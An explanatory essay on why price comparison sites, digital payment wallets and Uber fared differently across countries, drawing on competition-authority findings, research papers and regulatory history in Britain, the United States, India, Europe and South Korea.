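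Comparing many quotes saves drivers money because the cheapest insurer keeps changing. Mark Bailie of Compare the Market told the committee that insurers constantly adjust their prices to balance the risks they hold, and that even the best insurers are rarely cheapest more than 15% of the time. He said searching typically saves 20%. Bailie has an interest in saying so, but if he is roughly right, a driver who phones two or three insurers will usually miss the best price.

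### How the British sites grew

British insurers were selling car insurance without agents long before comparison sites existed. Direct Line began selling it by telephone in 1985, and others followed. The CMA describes two decades in which direct selling, first by phone and later online, replaced much of the work of traditional brokers. By the early 2000s many drivers were used to buying from a company they had never visited. Many insurers could also price a new customer's risk in a few minutes, so a comparison site only had to request quotes from all of them at once.

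Some insurers also built comparison sites. Admiral, then much smaller than Direct Line, launched Confused.com in 2002. By 2014 the insurer esure owned half of GoCompare, and the broker BGL owned Compare the Market. Of the four large sites, only MoneySuperMarket was not owned by an insurer or broker. The model in the section on suppliers suggests that an insurer with few loyal customers has little to lose by listing on a comparison site, and Admiral went further by paying to build one.

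The sites then spent heavily to attract drivers. In 2011 all four were among the ten biggest advertisers of car insurance, and they spent about half of their advertising money on television. GoCompare told the CMA that media made up around 90% of its costs. As the sites became better known, some insurers cut their own advertising and concentrated on offering a low price.

Paying comparison sites only for completed sales made it easier to start an insurance company. Suppose a new insurer wants 100,000 customers. At Compare the Market's average fee of £42, it would pay £4.2 million. If it spent the same amount on television advertising, it would pay before getting any customers and might attract very few. The CMA found that new insurers had entered the market through the sites by offering competitive prices instead of relying on a famous name.

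National rules also helped. Since January 2005 a single regulator has overseen car insurance sales throughout the United Kingdom, so an authorised site can serve every driver in the country. The first sites opened before then, but they never had to seek permission region by region either.

By 2012 the sites accounted for 55–65% of new car insurance and about 23% of all car insurance. They have grown more slowly since. The Digital Comparison Association put their share of new premiums at 55–60% in 2026, and their share of all policies is about a third. These figures come from different counts, but they suggest that the sites gained most of their share of new business within about ten years.

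### The insurers who held out

Bailie told the Lords committee that Compare the Market, founded in 2004, took 18 years to persuade Aviva to join and 20 years to persuade Direct Line. That would mean Aviva joined in 2022, but the CMA records that Aviva began selling through comparison sites in 2011. Bailie probably meant the Aviva brand itself, since the company also had a cheaper online brand, Quotemehappy.

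Direct Line's parent did something similar, keeping the Direct Line name off the sites while listing Churchill and Privilege, two other brands it owned. The invented insurer with a million customers would lose £2 million by listing and gain only £0.5 million. If it listed a second brand instead, its old customers would have no reason to look for it there, so it could earn most of the £0.5 million without losing the £2 million.

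The Direct Line brand joined price comparison sites in 2024, after a new chief executive had reviewed the company's strategy. City AM's *Direct Line to put flagship brand on price comparison sites* reports that the company had feared losing its direct relationship with customers, and suggests that it may also have wanted to avoid the sites' fees. According to Direct Line Group's *Direct Line insurance brand to launch on price comparison websites* (2024), the company designed new policies for the sites, with different features and levels of cover from those it sells itself.

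Insurers may sell separate products partly because their contracts with comparison sites stop them from selling the same policy more cheaply on their own websites. Suppose a policy costs £360 to provide and the site charges a £40 fee. The insurer could break even at £400 on the site and £360 on its own website, but the contract forbids the lower price. A company known for selling directly to customers would want to be able to charge less on its own website, and it can if it sells a different policy there.

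Marketing Beat's *Direct Line launches on price comparison websites as Aviva deal agreed* reports that Aviva agreed to buy Direct Line for £3.7 billion as the new policies went on sale. One company therefore now owns the two best-known holdouts.

The sites gained little when the biggest insurers joined. Steve Dukes of Confused.com told the Lords that the sites' share of all car and home policies had risen by one or two percentage points in the past few years. In Britain, the sites had grown large without these insurers, which joined once staying away was no longer viable.

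### The ban on pricing clauses

The sites' size gave them power over insurers. A third of the site users in the CMA's survey had looked at only one site when they last compared prices, and insurers thought the proportion was between 50% and 80%. An insurer that left a site lost the chance to sell to drivers who checked only that site. The large sites used this power to add contract clauses that limited what insurers could charge elsewhere.

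The CMA divided these clauses into two types. A narrow clause stops the insurer from offering a lower price on its own website than on the comparison site. A wide clause also stops it from offering a lower price on any other comparison site, and sometimes through any other channel.

Suppose an insurer charges £400 on site A, pays a £50 fee and keeps £350. Site B offers to cut its own fee to £30 if the insurer charges £380 there. The insurer would still keep £350, and drivers on site B would save £20. But if site A's contract contains a wide clause, the insurer must also charge £380 on site A, where it still pays £50 and would keep only £330. It will probably refuse site B's offer. Site B then has no reason to cut its fee, and site A can raise its own without losing customers to a cheaper rival.

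The CMA found that some insurers had turned down such offers because of wide clauses in their other contracts. It concluded that these clauses led to higher fees, less innovation and higher premiums, and it banned them in car insurance with an order dated 18 March 2015. It also barred sites that sell more than 300,000 car policies a year from achieving the same result by other means.

Narrow clauses remain legal. The CMA thought that drivers would stop trusting the sites if they could regularly find the same policy for less on the insurer's own website, and that the sites might not survive without that trust.

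The ban cannot explain why the sites succeeded in Britain, because they already had more than half of new business by 2012. It did not visibly shrink them either, but it may have changed who benefits from them. The CMA had found operating margins of around 25% at the large sites, a sign that drivers were not receiving all the savings from competition between insurers. In 2020 the CMA fined Compare the Market £17.9 million over similar clauses in home insurance, but a tribunal overturned the decision two years later.

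### Google Compare

Google failed to repeat the success of Britain's comparison sites, although it seemed well placed to do so because many people already began their search for insurance on Google. It opened a comparison service in Britain in 2012 and extended it to American car insurance in March 2015, beginning in California. It closed both on 23 March 2016, telling partners by email that the service had not been as successful as it had hoped.

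Insurance Times reports that Liberty Mutual, MetLife and several smaller American insurers joined the site, but State Farm, Geico, Allstate and Progressive did not. Those four sold roughly half of all private car insurance in the United States. Each had reasons to stay away. State Farm and Allstate sold mainly through tied agents, who would have lost commission to the site, and Geico and Progressive had spent years advertising to persuade drivers to come to them directly.

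The gaps made the service less useful, but drivers could still save money with it. A driver who pays State Farm $1,200 and sees a quote of $1,000 from Liberty Mutual can save $200 without knowing what Geico would charge. But the driver may suspect that a better price is missing and check Geico's website too.

Each American state also has its own insurance regulator and licences. Kaesler, Lorenz and Schollmeier (2018), in *Friends or foes*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey, say America has few comparison sites for its size partly because rules, agents and brands differ between states. They give more weight to the enormous sums that insurers selling directly spend on their own brands. State licensing makes a new site slower and more expensive to build, but it doesn't prevent one, since large insurers face the same state-by-state rules and still sell in nearly every state.

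In February 2016, the day after Google announced the closure, people in the trade offered other reasons, which Insurance Journal (2016) collected. Several said that Google did not understand insurance. Jeff Chesky, whose company ran online insurance agencies for banks, argued that customers still wanted a trusted adviser. His company had also worked with the retailer Overstock, which sold only a few thousand policies in its first nine months selling insurance. Chesky thought that shoppers in both cases would get a quote but not buy online.

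Figures in Celent's *One last look back at Google Compare* (2016) partly support him. Celent, a research firm, estimated that about 75% of shoppers researched insurance online, but that only 20–25% of new car policies were bought online. Google mainly encouraged people to buy online, so it was competing for a minority of sales.

Celent blamed the way Google charged. It believed Google was selling each lead, the details of a person who wanted a quote, to several insurers at once. Suppose ten insurers each pay $5 for every lead, one shopper in three buys a policy, and the insurers share the sales equally. Each insurer must then buy 30 leads, for $150, to gain one customer, which is close to Celent's estimate of the cost of using an independent agent. (Celent's own figure for this case is $82.50, which does not follow from its assumptions.) A British insurer pays only when it makes a sale. But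 MediaPost's *Google Getting Out Of Making Financial Service Comparisons* quotes a report that Google received a finder's fee for referrals, and if insurers owed that fee only on a sale, Celent's objection does not apply.

Google also had a better business to protect. Insurers paid it for advertisements beside its search results, and a comparison service could replace those advertisements. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people search for car insurance and 100 of them click on an advertisement for which the insurer pays $20. Google earns $2,000. If it instead earned $60 on each policy sold through its comparison service, 34 of those 1,000 people would have to buy one for it to earn as much. Two of Google's former partners gave this conflict as a likely reason, and Google wrote in its email that it would focus on AdWords, its advertising business.

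Google closed its British service on the same day as its American one, so reasons that apply only to America cannot fully explain the closures. In Britain it had one regulator to satisfy, few tied agents to compete with and customers already used to comparison sites. But it also faced four rivals there that spent most of their money on advertising. A software executive told Insurance Journal that he doubted whether the average American knew Google sold insurance. Google's advertising income and its weak marketing are the explanations that fit both countries.

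They explain why Google left, but not why other American sites stayed small. Compare.com is a better test of that. Its main owner, Admiral, knew from Confused.com how to run such a site. Unlike Google, it had no search advertising to protect. It let customers buy online, by phone or through an agent, and its chief executive said that it spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising. Yet no American site came close to Confused.com's position, and Admiral later sold Compare.com to Insurify. The remaining obstacles were the missing insurers, the separate state markets and the agents.

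### The American market now

Americans have since become much more willing to buy car insurance online. Rosanes's *Americans are getting car insurance a different way* cites JD Power's 2026 research, which found that customers bought 48% of new car policies online, up from 36% five years earlier. The 2026 figure is about twice Celent's estimate for 2016. This change could have favoured comparison sites, but the 48% also includes policies bought on insurers' own websites.

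Agents remain a major sales channel in the United States. CollisionWeek's *Auto Insurance Shopping Growth Slows in Second Quarter* (2026) reports that drivers had shopped around for nearly half of all American car policies in the previous 12 months, and that tied agents (called exclusive agents in the United States) had retaken the lead among sales channels. Finaccord's ten-year-old figure of under 5% for comparison sites may be too low, but even three times that share would be less than 15% of new business.

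JD Power found in 2026 that people shopping on insurers' websites and apps had trouble comparing prices and cover, and that this limited which insurers they considered. Comparison sites could help with this, so American drivers do not seem to be avoiding them because comparing is easy without one. Either the sites do not help enough, because important insurers are missing, or drivers prefer to finish the purchase with a person, a preference that could itself come from how American insurers have always sold.

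### Other countries

Finaccord's survey and the FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Market Study* (2019) cover countries besides these two. The FCA compared the British market with eight others, though it warned that the countries differ in law, culture and economy. Kaesler and colleagues estimate comparison sites' share of direct sales in 2017, a measure that excludes policies sold by agents.

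| Country | Share of the largest insurers | Strong rivals to comparison sites | Position of comparison sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | top five, 57% (car) | insurers' own websites, brokers | 31% of all car policies (2019 report) |
| Italy | top five, 51% | agents, with 79% of policies in 2017 | over a third of direct sales (2017) |
| Switzerland | top five, below 50% | agents | smaller than in Britain |
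| Germany | – | tied agents | over a third of direct sales (2017) |
| Australia | top four, over 70% | large insurers selling directly | smaller than in Britain, but growing |
| Netherlands | – | – | under a third of direct sales (2017) |
| France | – | tied agents, mutual insurers selling directly | – |
| United States | varies by state | tied and independent agents | under 5% of new buyers and switchers (2016) |

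The Italian and Swiss shares may cover more than car insurance.

A comparison site can grow large without the biggest car insurer. In Germany, that insurer, HUK-Coburg, refuses to appear on Check24, the leading comparison site, and has fought it in court. *HUK-Coburg gewinnt wiederholt gegen Check24* (2020) reports that a Cologne court ruled against Check24 over its "nowhere cheaper" guarantee, which HUK-Coburg had called misleading. The guarantee is hard to defend when the site does not include the country's largest car insurer.

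Other German insurers have compromised. Allianz put its online arm, Allianz Direct, on Check24 from September 2022 and described the partnership as aimed at price-sensitive customers. HDI developed a car policy with Check24 that is sold only through comparison sites. Like Direct Line's new products, these offers let an insurer compete for bargain hunters without showing its usual customers a lower price under the same name.

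In Italy, comparison sites do well among people who buy directly, but few people do. Agents sold 79% of general insurance policies in 2017, leaving 21% for all other channels. Even if that 21% were all direct sales and the sites had half of them, they would have sold only about 10% of policies. The sites are limited more by how few drivers buy directly than by drivers' dislike of comparing.

Australia comes closest to the case in which a few large insurers hold back a comparison site by staying off it. Its four largest insurers had more than 70% of the market, and the Australian competition authority told the FCA that many large insurers were reluctant to deal with comparison sites because the sites drive prices down. In France, the obstacle is instead mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders. They sell directly to a large public, and a driver who trusts one of them has less reason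 to look elsewhere.

### Is low concentration a cause or a result?

Market concentration only partly explains where comparison sites have grown large. The FCA suggested that comparison tools are more useful where many insurers compete, and that this might help explain why they are so common in Britain. Australia fits this explanation, with a concentrated market and small comparison sites. But the five largest insurers had a smaller share in Italy and Switzerland than in Britain, and comparison sites there sold fewer policies. Concentration also does not explain the difference between Britain and the United States. The four large American insurers missing from Google Compare had about half the American market, while Britain's top five had 57% of the British market.

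Comparison sites could also have increased the number of insurers, because they help small insurers enter and grow. The Department for Transport counted 100 firms underwriting British car insurance in its *Motor Insurance Taskforce* (2025), and Duffy said that MoneySuperMarket had 120 businesses on its panel, offering 200 products. But one company can own several brands and sell several versions of the same policy, so a long list does not prove there are many independent competitors.

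Market shares give little sign that comparison sites made the British market less concentrated. The ten largest insurers had about 70% of premiums in 2012. In the FCA's 2019 comparison, the five largest had 57%, so the next five would have needed only another 13 points between them to match the earlier figure. Aviva has since bought Direct Line, combining two of the largest insurers. Comparison sites seem to have made insurers compete harder on price without greatly reducing the large insurers' share. Comparing market shares before and after 2002 would be more useful, since telephone sellers may already have weakened the older insurers before the first site opened.

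A better explanation combines market concentration with how insurers sell. Finaccord named tied agents as a strong rival to comparison sites in every country it surveyed except Britain and Australia. Australia lacked powerful tied agents but had a few dominant insurers. Italy's market was less concentrated, but its insurers sold through agents. Among these countries, only Britain had neither dominant insurers nor strong tied agents, and many of its insurers were already selling to new customers by phone. This explanation fits the record, but with so few countries, some other pair of conditions could easily fit as well. Germany fits less well, because comparison sites there took more than a third of direct sales despite tied agents and an uncooperative market leader.

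## Are consumer habits a cause or a result?

Consumer habits are probably the most common explanation for a weak comparison site or an unused payment app. This explanation is hard to test because a country's shopping habits, contracts and prices developed together. An Italian who stayed with one insurer for ten years may have been loyal, or may have signed a ten-year contract. The best evidence comes from cases where a law, a price or the supply of cash changed while the population stayed the same.

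### Contracts that keep customers

Until 2006 Italian insurers could sell home and car policies lasting up to ten years, which customers could not cancel early. Suppose that contracts end evenly over time, and that 40% of drivers who are free to leave their insurer do so, roughly the British rate. The number of people who switch then depends heavily on the contract:

| Length of contract | Drivers free to leave in a year | Drivers who switch in a year |
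|---|---|---|
| One year | 100% | 40% |
| Four years | 25% | 10% |
| Ten years | 10% | 4% |

All three groups are equally willing to switch, but a comparison site has ten times as many possible sales in the first as in the last.

According to the FCA's 2019 comparison of insurance markets, a 2006 Italian law let customers leave each year with 60 days' notice. In 2009, insurers regained the right to hold customers for five years in return for a discount. In 2012, Italy abolished multi-year contracts for compulsory third-party motor cover and banned its automatic renewal. Italian drivers must therefore agree to a new contract every year and have at least 45 days to shop around, whereas British policies usually renew automatically.

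Premiums fell after 2012, partly because of a recession and perhaps also because competition increased. Comparison sites were growing too, but agents still had their 79% share of general insurance policies five years after the ban. This is only weak evidence of habit, because the figure includes home and business insurance, for which long contracts remained legal.

Swiss contracts commonly run for three to five years. They cost 5–10% less per year than one-year policies, and some insurers add a few free months at the start, so drivers can save money without searching again each year. Low switching in the second year may therefore reflect the discount for staying rather than loyalty. Drivers may leave early if the insurer raises the premium under a clause in the contract. Insurers also pay agents to sell the longer contracts. The Swiss regulator told the FCA that contracts had become shorter,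 partly because more people were buying online, so comparison sites may also be changing the contracts.

Most German car policies renew on 1 January. The credit-rating firm S&P called this an "effective barrier to entry" for comparison sites, according to City AM's *European consumers turn their noses up at price comparison websites*. A German driver who finds a cheaper quote in March usually has to wait until the next January to use it, and a site has to earn most of its car-insurance income in a few weeks. A shared renewal date is a smaller obstacle than a long contract, though, because every driver can switch insurers once a year and the sites know when to advertise.

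Short contracts don't guarantee that comparison sites will succeed. Belgian law limits general insurance contracts to one year, but the FCA counted Belgium among the countries where the sites were still growing.

Contract length may also reflect what customers want. In a 2013 American study of hurricane insurance that the FCA cites, five times as many people chose a multi-year policy as a one-year policy when both were fairly priced. British insurers, however, told the FCA that they had withdrawn multi-year policies because the policies sold poorly and were hard to price.

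### The British ban on charging loyal customers more

British insurers used to attract new customers with low prices and then raise the price at each renewal, a practice known as price walking. The FCA found that for a typical car-insurance risk, new customers paid £285 and customers of more than five years paid £370, 30% more. Since January 2022 an insurer may not charge a renewing customer more than it would quote an equivalent new customer for the same policy.

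The ban should have reduced switching if British drivers shop around to escape the yearly increase, but had little effect if they do so out of habit. Before the ban took effect, a commentator quoted by Actuarial Post expected switching to fall and warned that comparison sites could suffer badly.

Switching hardly changed at first. Chan and colleagues estimated it from the share of customers who left their insurer, which went from 39% to 40% in car insurance and from 26% to 25% in home insurance between 2020 and 2022. Recent customers left slightly more often than before, and long-standing customers slightly less often. The FCA had expected this, because the reforms made automatic renewal easier to cancel and removed the penalty for staying. But the measure also counts people who gave up insurance altogether, as some did when prices rose sharply in 2023.

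A larger fall came later. Insurance Times reports data from the research firm Consumer Intelligence showing that nearly 50% of car-insurance customers switched at renewal in late 2024, but only one in three did in June 2025, a record low. Ian Hughes, the firm's chief executive, credits the 2022 rule for the fall and says inflation delayed it. The cost of claims had pushed premiums up in almost every month from February 2022 to January 2024, so drivers still faced large increases at renewal and looked for cheaper cover. Once premiums settled, renewal prices were close to the previous year's and more people stayed.

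The same firm's figures show that switching rises sharply with the renewal price. According to Insurance Times, 12% of customers switched when their price was unchanged, compared with 70% when it rose by between £151 and £250. Some of the second group may have differed in other ways, such as having had a recent accident, but a fixed national habit could hardly explain such a large difference.

It is harder to say how much of the 2025 fall in switching the rule caused, because premiums also fell that year, which would discourage switching under any rule. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *LexisNexis Insurance Demand Meter U.K. Reveals Lowest Motor Insurance Switching Levels* (2026) reports that about 17,000 fewer people a day shopped for car insurance in 2025 than in 2024, and that 21% of shoppers switched in the last quarter. The company expects shopping and switching to rise again when premiums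 do. The comparison sites have survived the rule, and their share of all policies has risen a little.

### The price of staying put

Mark Bailie of Compare the Market told the Financial Services Regulation Committee that people consistently pay 20% more if they don't switch. The figure comes from *Regulating Inaction* (Coen, Gavazza and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 8 million quote requests made on Compare the Market between 2019 and 2023.

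The sample was drivers who had bought a policy through the site and, when they searched again a year later, could see that policy in the new list. After the rule began, the existing policy cost the median driver 40% more than the cheapest alternative. Some of that gap pays for features the driver had wanted from the start. If a driver first chose a policy costing 20% more than the cheapest, perhaps because it included breakdown cover, and a year later it cost 40% more, only the extra 20 percentage points count as a penalty for staying. On this stricter measure, the median was a little over 20%.

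The 20% is therefore how much people who searched again would have overpaid by renewing. Coen and colleagues expect the figure to be higher among people who never search. Half of their sample is under 30, compared with 14% of the population, and the company that supplied the data earns money when people switch.

The rule allows such a gap because it applies to one policy at a time. Suppose an insurer has many customers on a policy that costs £500. It can raise the price to £560 for everyone, including new customers, and offer new customers a slightly different policy for £490. Nobody on the old policy pays more than a new buyer of the same policy would. Coen and colleagues found that the third of insurers with the most existing customers went from offering about four policies each to about six after the rule, while the others added hardly any. Customers saved more by switching if their insurer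 had added a policy.

The regulator, the FCA, was more positive in its *Roadmap for retail insurance*, which reports that loyal customers no longer face the same penalty for renewing. Both findings can be correct, because the FCA compared what insurers charge new and existing customers, while Coen and colleagues compared a driver's renewal price with the cheapest price from any insurer.

Many British drivers do miss out on savings. The median driver in the Compare the Market data could find a policy for £681, so a 20% penalty would be about £136, and Bailie says a search takes ten minutes. But 88% of Consumer Intelligence's customers stayed when their renewal price was unchanged. They seem to react much more to a price rise since last year than to the saving available elsewhere. This is the best evidence for habit in car insurance, but it comes from the country where comparison sites are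 strongest.

### India's sudden shortage of cash

On 8 November 2016 the Indian government announced that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up 86.4% of the value of cash in circulation. People could deposit them in banks until the end of December, but the central bank limited withdrawals because it had printed few new notes in order to keep the plan secret. Cash in circulation fell by almost half in November, though people could still spend the money in their bank accounts electronically. The supply of cash was roughly back to normal by February 2017.

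*Shocks and Technology Adoption* (Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, 2023) uses records from India's largest digital wallet, an app for paying shops from a bank account, to study how shops responded. A shop needed only a phone and a bank account to join, and small shops paid no fees. The number of payments rose by more than 150% in the first week after the announcement and roughly doubled every week for about a month. Growth slowed when cash returned, and payments dipped in early February, but they grew again on average over the next two months. Central bank figures show that wallet use was still growing quickly at the end of 2019.

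Indians might have taken up phone payments in those years anyway, so Crouzet and colleagues compared districts to isolate the effect of the shortage. New notes reached the public through chest banks, the branches responsible for distributing currency. These branches mattered more in some districts than in others, so differences in the severity of the shortage probably had little to do with what shopkeepers thought of the wallet. Harder-hit districts gained more shops on the wallet and kept them. They also continued to add new shops faster than other districts after the limits on withdrawals ended.

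Habit could explain why a shopkeeper who started using the wallet in November kept using it, but it doesn't easily explain why a neighbour who hadn't adopted it during the cash shortage did so in March, when cash was plentiful. A better explanation is that more customers were paying by wallet by then.

Crouzet and colleagues built this into a critical-mass model. To take invented figures, suppose a shop that takes cash normally earns 100 rupees a day. With the wallet it earns 80, plus 40 multiplied by the share of shops that use it, so the wallet is better once more than half of them do. For three months a shortage cuts the cash earnings to 60, and each month one in five of the remaining cash-only shops changes over. In a district that began with 1% of shops on the wallet, 49% have it when cash returns. It then earns slightly less than cash, and shops drift back. A district that began with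 20% reaches 59%, so its shops stay and others join them. (In the full model, shopkeepers also consider how many others will join later.)

The records fit this pattern. Districts near cities where the wallet was already common responded more strongly, both during the shortage and afterwards. Being near such a city did not predict the spread of mobile phones or online loans, so these districts were probably not just quicker to adopt everything. Crouzet and colleagues fitted their model to the data and estimated that without the effect of shops on one another, adoption would have been 45% lower and already falling. They also estimated that a shortage about half as severe but twice as long would have raised long-run adoption by about 20%, with smaller differences between districts.

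Customers also changed their habits after India's demonetisation in November 2016, and those who had relied most on cash changed most. *Digital Payments and Consumption* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) found that for every 10 percentage points of greater prior dependence on cash, a person's use of digital payments rose by an extra 3.38 points. Heavy cash users had more room to change, but their earlier spending would have looked like a preference for cash. Nigeria's cash shortage in 2023 may have had a similar effect.

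A shock of this kind changes habits only where the alternative is cheap to adopt. Indians who already had debit cards used them more during the cash shortage, but the number of cards did not grow noticeably faster. To accept cards, a shop had to buy a terminal and pay fees.

### What habit can still explain

In the *UK Insurance Aggregators Market Analysis Report 2025*, 61.6% of British users said they chose their comparison site because they had used it before. This habit protects the established sites and may be one reason Google attracted few customers in Britain. But the survey does little to explain why Britain has strong comparison sites and America does not, because everyone in it was already using one. Drivers might also return to a site because it found them a good price last time, rather than out of habit.

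Age differences are better evidence that consumers' attitudes affect what suppliers offer. Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Demographics and Technology Diffusion* that young Indian adults were much more likely than older ones to use mobile payments, which gave shops with young customers more reason to accept them. A country with an older population might therefore adopt a payment service more slowly, even if everyone could use it.

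National differences in trust are harder to establish. S&P found that Spaniards who looked for car insurance online still preferred to buy it by phone. They may distrust websites, or they may phone to bargain or ask what the policy covers. S&P also found that brokers and agents in continental Europe had kept their customers partly by putting their own services online. A German who buys through the family broker's new website has started buying online without changing brokers.

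Americans and Britons differ less in their willingness to shop around than the size of their comparison sites suggests. A 2025 GlobalData survey reported by Life Insurance International found that 44.3% of British car-insurance customers shopped around but stayed with their insurer, while 27.6% switched. So about 72% shopped around, and 38% of those switched. In the United States in 2025, 57% shopped around and about 30% of those switched. The surveys are not identical, but the gap is far too small to explain the difference in the sites' success.

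Beyond the effects of contracts, prices and options, habit seems to explain delays of a few years, differences between age groups, and some people's preference for buying through a person. Only that preference could account for much of the gap between Britain and America, and nobody has tested it properly because the largest American insurers have stayed off the comparison sites. If State Farm and Geico listed their prices on one and most drivers still finished the purchase with an agent, habit would be the most likely reason.

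## Ride-hailing: one company, different rules

Comparisons of insurance or mobile money across countries can't easily separate the effect of the company from that of the market, because both differ. Ride-hailing avoids part of that problem, because Uber took much the same app to 84 countries between 2011 and 2017. It usually opened with a legal limousine service, then added a cheap one, called UberX in America and UberPop in Europe, in which ordinary people drove their own cars. Taxi companies objected almost everywhere, but the disputes ended very differently from place to place.

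### Three countries, three disputes

The political scientist Kathleen Thelen compared the United States, Germany and Sweden in *Regulating Uber* (2018). She collected 631 articles about Uber published in their leading newspapers up to June 2016 and recorded which issues and groups appeared in each.

| | United States | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 358 | 184 | 89 |
| Issues that stood out | passenger safety, drivers' employment status | unfair competition | tax |
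| Groups that appeared most often | city governments (28%), taxi industry (23%) | taxi industry (58%) | national government (36%), tax authorities (28%) |
| Result by 2018 | most cities let private drivers work | courts banned private drivers | licensed drivers only, with new tax reporting planned |

In the United States, Uber dealt with one city at a time. Most big cities limited taxis by issuing a fixed number of permits, called medallions, and the owners had a lot to lose. A New York medallion was worth about $1.3 million in 2014 and about $250,000 two years later. But cities competed to attract the popular new service, and some state legislatures overruled those that wanted stricter rules. Taxi owners also found few allies, and transit agencies in Atlanta and Dallas signed partnerships with Uber. Unions wanted drivers to count as employees, because many American benefits, including health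 insurance, depend on having a job. The question went to court, and Uber kept recruiting passengers while the cases dragged on.

German taxi companies had three national associations and acted together. Uber launched UberPop in Berlin in April 2014 and in Hamburg that July, where an injunction followed within days. In September a court halted the service nationwide, and the Frankfurt judgment of March 2015 confirmed the ban. The early court orders also discouraged drivers from signing up. Passengers in Munich had long waits, and the service never reached critical mass. The taxi companies presented themselves as part of the public transport system, and politicians on the left and right agreed. The head of the federal competition authority welcomed Uber's arrival but had little effect on the outcome.

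Sweden removed its limits on taxi numbers and fares in 1990. Taxi brands there already worked rather like Uber, since they took bookings and set prices but owned no cars. Many licensed drivers were happy to switch, because Uber took only 20% of each fare, while other brands took about 35% and charged a monthly fee.

Uber's trouble in Sweden came from the taxi meter, which tax officials used to check drivers' earnings. Uber's app calculated the fare, so its drivers typically set the meter to the minimum of 90 kronor and ignored it. On a hypothetical 300-krona ride, the driver received 240 kronor after Uber's cut, but the meter showed 90. Uber paid its drivers from the Netherlands, so the Swedish tax agency had no record of the full amount.

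Taxi companies complained that tax evasion let Uber's drivers undercut them. Unions joined them because taxes pay for most Swedish social benefits, which people receive whether or not they are employees. Uber ended UberPop in May 2016 but kept its service with licensed drivers. A government commission proposed letting such cars replace the conventional meter with equipment that reports fares to the authorities, and rules of this kind took effect in 2021.

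The same service caused different disputes because countries relied on taxis, employers and taxes for different things. An American driver who is not an employee may lose health cover, while a Swedish one keeps it, but the state may collect too little tax to pay for it.

Thelen also considered simpler explanations. Strict taxi rules cannot explain why Germany and the United States differed, since both had them. Good public transport may have held Uber back in Germany, but it did not do so in Sweden or New York. Party politics mattered little, because the main parties in each country mostly agreed.

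Newspaper coverage may not reflect what decided the result. Unions appeared in 15% of the American articles and only 8% of the Swedish ones, although they had more influence in Sweden. The three countries also differ in too many ways to be sure which difference mattered most.

### Is Uber a transport company?

Uber argued in Europe that it was an online service connecting drivers with passengers, not a transport company. The distinction mattered because EU law generally prevents governments from requiring advance permission for online services but lets them license transport. A taxi drivers' association in Barcelona sued Uber in 2014, and the Spanish court asked the EU's highest court which description was right.

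In December 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Uber was organising transport, because drivers and passengers could not do without the app and Uber had "decisive influence" over the conditions in which drivers worked (summarised in *The service provided by Uber connecting individuals with non-professional drivers*, 2017). Each country could therefore regulate it.

The ruling permitted bans but did not require any. Uber said nothing would change in most EU countries, where it already worked under transport law, according to Agence Europe's *Uber provides transport services that can be regulated by the member states*. The ruling did lead some lenient countries to act. Bulgaria and Slovakia adopted rules in 2018 and 2019, according to *Platforms´ regulatory disruptiveness and local regulatory outcomes in Europe* (Drapalova and Wegrich, 2024).

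In December 2020 the same court reached a different conclusion about Star Taxi App, a Romanian company. Passengers in Bucharest used its app to choose from a list of available taxis and paid the driver, who paid the company a monthly subscription. *A service that puts taxi passengers directly in touch with taxi drivers* (2020) explains that the company was running an online service because it did not choose the drivers, set the fare or control the cars. Bucharest could still require the authorisation it already demanded from telephone dispatchers, but only if the conditions were justified and made sense for an app.

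European governments therefore have wide powers to keep out an app that sets fares and controls drivers, but less freedom to keep out one that only finds passengers a licensed taxi.

### Leaving and coming back: Denmark, Hungary and Germany

Uber opened in Denmark in 2014 and left in April 2017, as the government was introducing a law that required every taxi to have a meter and seat sensors. A union campaign about tax evasion had already turned public opinion against Uber. The same law phased out limits on the number of taxis, which made entry easier for companies willing to use licensed drivers. Uber returned in 2025 by working with Drivr, a Danish taxi company, and later that year agreed to buy Dantaxi, the country's largest taxi company.

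In 2016, after taxi drivers blocked streets in central Budapest, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the authorities block the apps of unlicensed taxi services. Uber left that July. It returned in 2024 in partnership with Főtaxi, an established Budapest taxi company. Taxis in the city charge an official rate, so Uber can find passengers for drivers but cannot compete on price.

Uber never left Germany completely. When Thelen was writing, the app offered ordinary taxis in Berlin and cars with licensed drivers in Munich, and she thought its German business was almost over. Uber has since expanded to most of the large cities by sending its bookings to hire-car firms, which the law treats separately from taxis. Their licensed drivers can carry only people who have booked, and after a trip the car must return to base unless another booking has come in. A driver who takes someone 10 km out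 of town may therefore have to drive the 10 km back unpaid.

In exchange, hire-car firms can set their own fares, while cities set taxi fares. Taxi companies consider this unfair, and since 2021 cities have been able to impose minimum fares on hire cars. The number of registered hire cars does not show Uber's share of trips, because one car can serve several apps as well as its operator's own bookings.

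### South Korea: a popular service loses

Reuters reports that South Korea allowed only licensed taxis to offer ride-hailing and barred car-rental firms from supplying drivers, except for vans with 11 to 15 seats. In late 2018 the start-up Tada used this exception to offer rides by app in 11-seat vans. The rides cost more than ordinary taxis but were popular. The Korea Times' *Setback to innovation* (2020) reports 1.7 million users.

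Tada defeated a criminal charge over its service in February 2020. Just over two weeks later, on 6 March, parliament changed the law so that vans could be rented with a driver only for at least six hours or for trips to or from an airport or port. The company had more than a year to comply, but it decided to close the van service on 10 April (Baek, 2020, *Tada forced to end van-hailing service in April*).

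Chambers' *Korean transportation law amended to open way for taxi hailing platform businesses* (2020) explains that the law also created three legal types of business. A company could bring existing taxis under its own brand, simply match taxis with passengers, or run its own cars with freelance drivers, as Tada had done. The third type required a special licence and payments into a public fund.

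The payment was 5% of sales, 800 won a trip or 400,000 won a month per vehicle. Asia Business Daily's *Promised to Create More Tada Services... Reality Is a 'KakaoTaxi Kingdom'* cites a Korea Startup Forum estimate that an operator would make a profit of about 476 won a trip before the payment. Paying 800 won would turn that into a loss of about 324 won. But the forum used the option that is most expensive for short trips. On a hypothetical 9,000-won fare, 5% is 450 won, so the operator would still make a profit of about 26 won, though that would leave almost nothing to invest.

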